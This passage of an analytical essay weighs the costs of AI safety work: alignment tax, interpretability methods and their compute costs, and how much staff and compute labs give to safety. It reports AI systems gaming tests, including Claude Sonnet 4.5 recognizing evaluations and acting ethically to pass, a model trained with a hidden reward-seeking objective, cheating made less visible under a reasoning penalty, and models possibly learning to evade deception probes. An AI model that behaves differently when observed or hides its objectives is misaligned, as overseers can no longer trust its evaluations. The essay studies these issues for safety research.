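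The theory also predicts how the tax changes as models grow. A model represents more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so even unrelated concepts must overlap a little. Young calculates that this accidental overlap adds about *m*/*d* to the tax rate, where *m* is the number of abilities unrelated to safety and *d* is how many numbers the activations contain. With 100 such abilities, the overlap adds 0.1 if the activations contain 1,000 numbers and 0.01 if they contain 10,000. But if *m* grows as fast as *d*, this part of the tax doesn't shrink.

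Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves and remains at any model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. A developer could distinguish the two kinds of overlap by measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes in the same family. If the tax falls with size, larger models will mostly solve the problem. If it levels off, the developer has to accept the loss or change what it asks of the model.

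Askell and colleagues' results slightly resemble this, since the loss on programming vanished in larger models while the loss on Lambada didn't. But they were mostly testing a prompt, and small models may have processed it poorly. Young reports no new experiments and doesn't count the theory's fit with earlier findings as evidence for it. The theory also assumes small changes and average questions. Making a model resist people who are trying to trick it probably weakens it more.

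### When the loss is the purpose

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its new Kimi model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so Moonshot had to change the model itself to limit misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot still described the model as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

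Applying the SAVeR² definition of the tax to hacking instead of reasoning gives Moonshot a tax of 9.5 points. But Moonshot wanted to reduce hacking ability, so the figure measures both the safeguard's intended effect and the ability it took away from people who defend computer systems.

The safeguard removed only about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking over its predecessor. The new model was still far better at hacking, presumably in part because it was better at programming generally. Young expects this kind of overlap to persist as models grow. Moonshot could have reduced the hacking score further, but at some point that would probably have weakened ordinary programming too, which is much of what its customers pay for. The removal doesn't seem to have harmed Moonshot's position. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis,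 an independent tester, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

### Whether alignment methods sped up the industry

The InstructGPT results suggest an objection to the idea of an alignment tax. If people prefer a small aligned model to an unaligned one a hundred times its size, alignment research may have done more to advance AI products than a lot of capability research. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. The same training also made the model better at following bad instructions, so when asked to write something toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

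Some people who worry about AI risk think research on human feedback did harm because it turned an awkward text predictor into something companies could sell, which brought in money and attention that sped up the AI race. Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI until early 2021, defended the research in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular. He argued that training a model to imitate good conversations works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it became valuable. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

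He also thought avoiding the method could backfire. People would underestimate what AI could do, invest less for a while and then speed up abruptly when they realized their mistake. Researchers would also have less experience with basic alignment methods before moving on to harder problems.

A critic who debated Christiano online replied that human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and credited at least half of its impact to human feedback, which would make the research responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. He credited most of that effect to a convenient free product and a better underlying model, since the public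 hadn't noticed how much AI had improved.

The participants also disagreed about why Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in early 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and took its behavior as evidence that a company couldn't sell a chatbot without such training. Another participant thought Microsoft had just done the simpler kind of training badly.

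Neither side could observe what would have happened without the research. Christiano is more convincing about who would have done the work, because someone soon discovers a method that makes a product much more attractive. But even a speedup of a few weeks matters, since the usual complaint about safety is that it wastes weeks. If the critic is right, human feedback sped up the whole field by about as much as Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of one model.

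The result doesn't apply to all alignment research. Customers want models that follow instructions, so this ability raises a model's value almost by definition. Refusing to help with a pathogen or behaving the same way when nobody is watching adds much less to sales, although large customers may come to insist on that consistency.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Alignment can be difficult to tell from capability, even when researchers try to measure them separately. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with both general ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

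Askell and colleagues had noticed the problem in their own tests. Larger models did somewhat better even without the alignment prompt. The honesty questions probably depended most on capability because they partly measured accuracy, and a model that knows more gives fewer false answers even if it is no more honest.

This complicates the optimistic view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which holds that more capable models have also become more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. The improvement may be real, which would mean that capability and some kinds of safety don't compete, but some of it could come from models understanding the specifications better. The essay also argues that alignment hasn't improved fast enough to match the higher stakes, and lists dishonesty and reward gaming among the unsolved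 problems.

*Safetywashing* proposes to count research as safety work only if its goals can be separated empirically from general capability. That would make safety budgets more accurate, but human feedback training would then count mostly as capability research. The remaining safety work would appear to slow AI development more, because the category would exclude work that improves capability enough to make up for the resources it uses.

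### From lost points to lost time

Even a real loss on a benchmark may not slow a company's research. Suppose a developer's models gain 2 points a month on some test, and safety training takes 3 points off each model's score. Each release is then a month and a half behind where it would have been without the training, but the models still improve by 2 points a month. The company falls further behind only if the loss grows with each new model.

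The loss slows research when a company uses the weakened model to help build the next one. If AI does work that takes half of a company's research time, and safety training makes it 4 percent less productive, projects take about 2 percent longer, so a six-month project would finish about four days late. A loss as large as the one from DirectRefusal would slow research far more, but a company that saw its model lose half of its reasoning ability would change the training before using the model.

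A developer could also give its own researchers a copy of the model saved before safety training. This would avoid the loss of ability where it matters most for the speed of AI development, but it would put the least trustworthy version of the model in charge of code, experiments and perhaps the training of its successor. Alignment training that damages research ability gives companies a reason to do this, so reducing the damage makes a model safer inside the company as well as more useful.

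The experiments with the largest losses are also a poor guide to losses at frontier companies. They used a thousand examples of safety data and models with 32 billion weights or fewer, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Larger developers can try many mixtures of data and keep the one that weakens the model least. But that search takes researchers and chips, and comparing scores before and after training doesn't measure this work, even if a team spends four months reducing the measured loss to zero.

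## What interpretability research costs and what it returns

Interpretability research leaves the model it studies unchanged, so it can't lower the model's scores as alignment training can. A developer commits researchers' time and computing power to it, mostly before anyone knows whether the results will be useful.

### Splitting a model's signals into features

Much of a language model consists of neurons, units that each produce one activation per token. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons weren't a natural unit for people trying to understand a model, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

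A sparse autoencoder is a second, shallow network meant to undo this mixing. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. The autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and computes a much longer list, *f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), in which σ sets nearly every entry to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one "feature," ideally a concept that a person would recognize. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂. Training minimizes the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a fixed penalty *λ* for each feature in use.

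Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for poetry and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly as 3 units of French plus 4 of poetry, or as 5 units of cooking. The second way has a lower penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. Training doesn't test whether the model was really representing cooking.

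Training one autoencoder doesn't take much computation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. The computation adds up when researchers want one for every part of a model. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 on the Gemma 2 models, covering three places in each layer of the two smaller models. This took over 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, or at least 11 times as much as OpenAI's final training runs for InstructGPT.

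The project also needed a lot of storage, about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations. The activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in the 9-billion-weight model filled about 100 tebibytes. The team kept the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once.

For a frontier company, these amounts are small. The full set of autoencoders used about 0.06 percent of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. A frontier model would need a much bigger set, but a company that can afford the model can probably afford the autoencoders. University researchers often can't afford such a set, which is why DeepMind gave its set away.

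### Following a computation through the model

A list of features shows which concepts are present in a model but not how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that is meant to show the steps the model takes. The researchers first train a "cross-layer transcoder," which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of the model's neurons. Each of its features reads the model's signals at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with these features produces a version of the model that is easier to read.

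For a given prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. One feature's effect on another is then the first feature's activation times a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight toward a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to "Texas." A program computes all these effects, draws them as a graph and discards the weak ones.

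Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas," which then helped produce "Austin." A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the real one, so they tested the result in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento."

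Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train transcoders for two Gemma models. They didn't give a total for Haiku, but its transcoder had 6 times as many features as the larger Gemma model's and was trained on about 5.3 times as much text. If Haiku had the same dimensions as that Gemma model, training its transcoder would have taken about 32 times as much computation. Haiku may well be larger, which would raise the figure.

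| Model studied | Features | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | about 123,000 (rough estimate) |

At $3 an hour, these come to about $630, $11,500 and $370,000. Staff time probably costs more. The circuit-tracing paper has 27 authors, and if each cost Anthropic $1 million a year and spent three months on the project, their time cost $6.75 million.

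Using the finished tool also takes staff time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, each success takes about 12, and even the successes explain only a small part of what the model did. At this rate, nobody could work through the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning by hand.

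Probes avoid nearly all of this expense. But to use them, researchers have to know what they are looking for and have labeled examples of it, while an autoencoder or a circuit graph can reveal things they weren't looking for.

### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic tested this kind of discovery in a 2025 "auditing game." One group of researchers gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the reward models used in training would score highly, including things nobody wanted, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four other teams investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

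In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei describes a game in which teams searched a model for a flaw that people had planted in it. He writes that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. This suggests that access to a model's internals helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The game also involved only one model, its flaw was planted, and the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a real model might be looking for a flaw that isn't there, and would have trouble knowing when to stop.

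Later in 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to help assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

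To correct for this, they recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a similar one about talking to a real user. The difference between the two gave them a direction that roughly represented "this is a test." When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Some of these cases may be a side effect, because changing a model's activations can itself cause odd behavior. But a company that trusted the original result would have concluded that the problem was solved.

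This is probably the best evidence that interpretability can be worth the resources it takes. The method used just one pair of prompts and no autoencoder, and it required little understanding of how Sonnet worked. But it did need people who were used to working with activations and who suspected that a perfect score was too good to be true.

Research in 2026 extended auditing to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in models before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in the models. They also examined "unlearning," training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. This matters to a developer that publishes its weights, because a user might be able to recover the knowledge,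 and an ordinary test of the model's answers could miss that it is still there.

### Where simpler methods won

DeepMind's attempts to use its own autoencoders were discouraging. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features could detect harmful requests, including some disguised with types of jailbreak absent from the training examples. They expected features to do well, since a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead than one that can use any pattern in the activations.

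An ordinary probe did almost perfectly on about 3,850 unfamiliar examples. A detector based on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, such as with brackets at the end, so a detector could separate them by formatting instead of harmfulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could reveal such problems about as well.

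Autoencoders may also find the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features, much as the two-number example above has two exact solutions.

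DeepMind's researchers had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, partly trying to improve that kind of reconstruction score. Nanda, who leads the team, said that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). The largest loss in the whole effort may be the months that a leading team spent on a measure that didn't show whether the work was useful. Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had put too much effort into autoencoders, and DeepMind made them a lower priority.

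By December 2025, the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts with a practical problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests, and tries the simplest methods first. It gives curiosity-driven projects about two weeks before looking for an objective task to check their findings. Nanda still thinks autoencoders are good for generating unexpected hypotheses, but he says probes and steering (adding or subtracting a direction, as with Sonnet 4.5) work better when researchers already know which concept they want. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

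### How much understanding is enough

Amodei hopes for much more. In his 2025 essay, he describes a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected a reliable version within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei worried that very powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

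Interpretability is directly connected to the speed of AI development. Amodei suggested that democracies with a lead of one or two years could use part of it to wait for interpretability tools to mature. The wait is worthwhile only if the tools are on course to work. Otherwise, a company that pauses for interpretability loses time and learns little it can use when it resumes.

The evidence so far is closer to DeepMind's view. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic may have found only about 3 percent of them. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The successes with Sonnet 4.5 and with probes relied on very partial understanding.

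The practical approach also has a weakness, because researchers can test their methods only on problems that current models have. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a test set but fail against a model that deceived strategically. Deeper understanding might reveal that it was responding to the wrong thing. There is still a case for some ambitious research, but a much weaker one for making every other safety plan depend on it.

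### Reading the neurons directly

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, and warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

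Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim on another model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the model that turn on selectively, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then described what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and telling apart two passages about similar subjects would be harder.

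Two weeks later, Anthropic published supporting results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). The paper examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and both times it was adding "John" to the output. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

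If these results hold up, researchers can skip training a second model, which would remove most of the computing and storage costs described above. It would also save time before a release, because neurons are available as soon as training ends, while an autoencoder takes days to train and more time to check. Someone still has to describe the neurons, but agents can now do much of that work. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already traced circuits through neurons in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, after finding that neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features.

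The savings may be smaller for large models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, keeping the rise in error at 2.9 percent. The share of neurons needed per token fell with size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so there is more to read, but it has about 100 times as many weights, so the reading grows more slowly than the model.

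It is also unclear whether any of this applies to the most capable systems. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that companies don't publish the architectures of their leading models. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but about as good as trained methods at steering models.

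### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Knowing how a model works could help a developer build a better one, and this has happened in a few documented cases. Anthropic's early interpretability research described "induction heads," parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. In 2022, researchers led by Daniel Fu and Tri Dao, then at Stanford, turned this ability into a test and found that a promising alternative to the standard language-model architecture did badly on it. They designed a new architecture, H3, that passed. The well-known Mamba architecture later built on H3.

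Nobody has measured how much time this saved. Other researchers might have noticed the weakness anyway, since copying from earlier text is a basic skill for a language model. But the case shows that model designers can use a published interpretability result as a design target.

In the same year, Anthropic tried to make a model easier to interpret by changing the function that computes neurons' activations, to discourage each neuron from mixing concepts. The model performed worse until the researchers added another processing step, which restored performance but may have let some of the mixing back in. This looks more like an alignment tax than a speedup.

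Capability research can also help interpretability, even when that isn't its aim. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image model, with architectural improvements that other people had invented to help deep networks learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99 percent, with no change in the model's size or training data.

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape training, an approach it calls "intentional design." Its early example is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Customers would pay for a model that makes fewer of them, so this is capability research as much as safety research. Amodei also expects commercial benefits. He notes that lenders can't legally use a model for some mortgage decisions unless they can explain them. Better explanations would open up such markets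 and bring in revenue, but wouldn't necessarily make the next model arrive sooner.

Training on interpretability signals has a risk that ordinary product improvements don't. If a developer rewards a model for not triggering a "deception" probe, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Similarly, in a small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, a penalty on written reasoning made cheating less visible without reducing it. A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking, but it would give up some of the improvement that training on them might have produced.

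### Publishing what researchers find

The argument for publishing is strongest when a method is useful for checking models and does little to improve them. Amodei counts published safety methods as part of his Race to the Top, and interpretability has a good record of publishing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools that works on popular open models. Several groups have since built their own versions. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, the first release reused transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Google later released a larger set for the Gemma 3 models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes this set as covering the whole family, up to 27 billion weights.

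The case against publishing is that a company can't choose who reads its work. A finding about how models copy text helps people who design models as well as people who audit them, and there are far more designers. A company that publishes may therefore pay for all the research and help its rivals build faster. But if it keeps the finding secret, its own capability teams can still use it, so secrecy is more likely to protect the company's lead than to slow AI development.

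In his 2025 essay, Amodei also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations, and said that those who disliked this should invest in it too. That could work as an incentive, but it conflicts somewhat with publishing, since the advantage won't stay unique for long if everyone can download the tools. Anthropic may be able to publish its methods and still keep an advantage by not sharing what it learns about Claude.

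A reasonable rule would be to publish tools for detecting problems fairly freely and to think harder before publishing results that point to a specific improvement in architecture or training. This rule is difficult to apply because induction heads probably looked like pure science when Anthropic described them, yet they later informed the design of H3.

### Compared with guarding the model from outside

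A filter costs a company money every time a customer uses a model, and the company can measure the benefit fairly quickly. Interpretability research takes money and skilled people for years before it produces any benefit, and it may produce none. Such people are scarce. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worked on pragmatic interpretability. Many of them could probably do capability research instead, so hiring ten more may slow a company's progress more than one would expect from their salaries.

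When interpretability research pays off, the return can be large. Based on Anthropic's published overheads, replacing the small screening model in its misuse classifiers with a probe saves very roughly $58 million for every $1 billion spent on computing to serve customers. That saving could pay for a good deal of research, though probes are one of the field's simplest methods.

Interpretability methods transfer between models better than their products do. Anyone who traces circuits can use Anthropic's method, but a transcoder trained on one model is of little use on another. Some products can be reused within a model family. Smith and colleagues adapted an existing autoencoder to a chat model with a little extra training and got results about as good as from training a new one. Shone and Dunlap found that models reuse neuron functions from pretraining during further training, so descriptions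 of the original model's neurons may still help with the later version.

Some people would conclude that a company should work on external safeguards and leave interpretability to universities. A bank can limit what a cashier is able to steal without understanding the cashier's brain. A developer can restrict what a model can reach, have another model check its actions and require approval for the dangerous ones. If three independent checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, only 0.1 percent get past all three. These measures also work today, whereas a method for fully understanding a model's internals might arrive too late or never.

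That calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a model that detects when it is being tested can pass every test at once, and Sonnet 4.5 came close to doing so. Filters have a similar weakness. Amodei points out that developers can find jailbreaks only one at a time, and they can't design a filter to catch a hidden objective they don't know about. As models get better at predicting how people will check them, more safeguards will probably fail together. Looking inside the model is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

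But interpretability could fail for the same reason. Current tools already struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps, and a model trained against those tools might learn to evade them too. Interpretability also doesn't stop anything by itself, so a company that finds a hidden objective in a model still has to add a filter, restrict the model or hold it back.

For a company acting alone, this favors spending most on safeguards that work now, while keeping an interpretability team large enough to check whether they still work. The team can do this without understanding the whole model. On Sonnet 4.5, a single direction was enough to show that a perfect score was wrong. The team would become more valuable as models got better at recognizing tests. If researchers can read neurons directly, each new model would also take less work to examine.

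## Company figures on the staff and compute given to safety

How much safety work slows a company's research depends partly on the share of staff and compute it uses. Developers have published few figures on this, and the best known before 2026 came from a promise that OpenAI apparently didn't keep.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the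 team's requests for chips and that, according to people who knew the team's situation, the team never got close to 20 percent.

Kahn also found the promise ambiguous. It could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end.

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI promised only a fifth of the compute it had in mid-2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two and less than 1 percent after three. Promising a fifth of its total compute as that total grew would have been a far larger commitment.

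### Anthropic's figure for one week in July

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. From July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development (R&D), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. R&D driven by AI used about 12 percent. The two shares may overlap, since agents can also do safety research.

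The 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, so it presumably leaves out the misuse classifiers that run on customers' requests. The same safety work is a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. If R&D took 60 percent, that work took 3.6 percent of the total, somewhat less than the 5 percent allocated to safety research in Gan's economic model.

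The amount is large in dollars. Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, and 3.6 percent of that is about $360 million. Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute in 2023. A safety team can therefore have far more chips than it had three years ago, even though the company gives nearly all its compute to other work.

One week is a short sample, and a single big experiment could shift the split. Anthropic has a good reason to publish compute figures rather than, say, counts of safety papers. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process." An outsider can check how many chips ran a job more easily than how hard a team was thinking about safety. Companies could use such figures to reserve compute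 for safety work or to limit how much of it AI research agents may use. Anthropic did not adopt either measure in this publication, though it expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing.

### More than 100 people change jobs

In November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and reassigned more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas reports that in the preceding months it had already moved dozens of employees from those teams to alignment and security work indefinitely.

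This transfer covers both alignment, which is internal safety work, and security, monitoring and safeguards, which mostly protect the model from outside. The total therefore doesn't show how much more effort Anthropic is putting into understanding and shaping its models. If 80 of the 100 went to security, for example, at most 20 would have gone to alignment research.

The split also affects how many chips the new work needs. An engineer who restricts network access needs hardly any, but a researcher who switches from reinforcement learning experiments on programming to ones on honesty may need as many as before. Moving people into internal safety work can therefore take more compute from capability research than moving the same number into security.

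The 100 people transferred make up only about 3 percent of Anthropic's workforce, which is more than 3,500 according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But most employees don't build models. The transfer would amount to a tenth of those who do if there are 1,000 of them, or a fifth if there are only 500.

### What a tenth of the researchers is worth

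Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and moves 100 of them to safety. Output usually grows more slowly than staff, because people duplicate each other's work and try the most promising ideas first. One rough assumption is that output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Moving the 100 researchers then cuts output by about 5 percent (√0.9 ≈ 0.95), and work that would have taken a year takes about 20 days longer. If the company moves a fifth of its researchers, output falls by about 11 percent.

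This estimate leaves out chips, which researchers need to find out whether their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that includes both:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With a tenth less labor and the same compute, progress falls by 5.6 percent, close to the first estimate. If the departing researchers also take a tenth of the compute, progress falls by 10 percent.

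Compute may also be the only real limit on output. In that case, researchers have more good ideas than they have the chips to test. Losing 100 of 1,000 people wouldn't reduce the company's output as long as the remaining 900 could keep every chip busy, but losing a tenth of its chips would reduce output by a tenth.

| What moves from capability to safety work | Fall in output if it grows with the square root of staff (percent) | Fall by Greenblatt's formula (percent) | Fall if compute is the only limit (percent) |
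|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the researchers | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0 |
| A tenth of the compute | 0 | 4.6 | 10 |
| A tenth of both | 5.1 | 10 | 10 |

A company short of chips could therefore announce a large transfer of staff to safety research and lose almost no speed, as long as it didn't reassign chips as well. Its new safety researchers would then struggle for compute, as Leike said his team sometimes did at OpenAI.

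A rough estimate using Greenblatt's formula also suggests that Anthropic gave up little progress by using compute for safety research in July. If the company had used that 6 percent of its R&D compute for capability work instead, capability compute would have risen from 94 to 100 units, or by 6.4 percent. Progress would then have been 2.8 percent faster with the same staff, or 6.4 percent faster if compute were the only limit.

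The staff estimates are much less certain, because they assume that the people who move are average and that their new work does nothing for capability. Neither assumption is likely to be quite right. A company serious about safety might move some of its best engineers, which would make the loss larger. But a good alignment method can improve a product, as with InstructGPT, and faster monitoring frees chips. Customers may notice the absence of the inference engineers before researchers do, although research agents and reinforcement learning also depend on fast inference.

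### When AI agents work most of the hours

These calculations count people, who now work a minority of the hours at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, having first exceeded employees' hours only in March. In Anthropic's research organization the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a post by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR.

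The ratio depends heavily on how the researchers counted. They included only sessions that employees started themselves and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. They added up the time of all the subagents in a session, so ten subagents working for an hour count as ten agent hours. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

The effect of losing researchers depends partly on whether agents can work without them. At 19 agent hours to one human hour, a tenth of the researchers account for only 0.5 percent of all hours worked. If agents carried on without them and each hour were equally valuable, output would barely change. But if each researcher can direct only a limited number of agents, a tenth of the agents' work is also lost, and the loss in output is again about 5 percent or more.

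The evidence from Anthropic is closer to the second case. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person's input. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents, for example by planning their work or building dashboards to follow it, rose from 10 to 22 percent. When human attention is this scarce, moving 100 experienced people takes away both their own hours and the agent work they would have directed. If a company moved so many people that nobody was left to check its capability agents, the move could even harm safety more than it reduced speed.

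Agents have clearly increased the amount of code engineers produce. PyTorchKR reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) per person as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose a lot. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as human-written code. The engineers hadn't adopted agents at random times, though, so something else may explain part of the rise.

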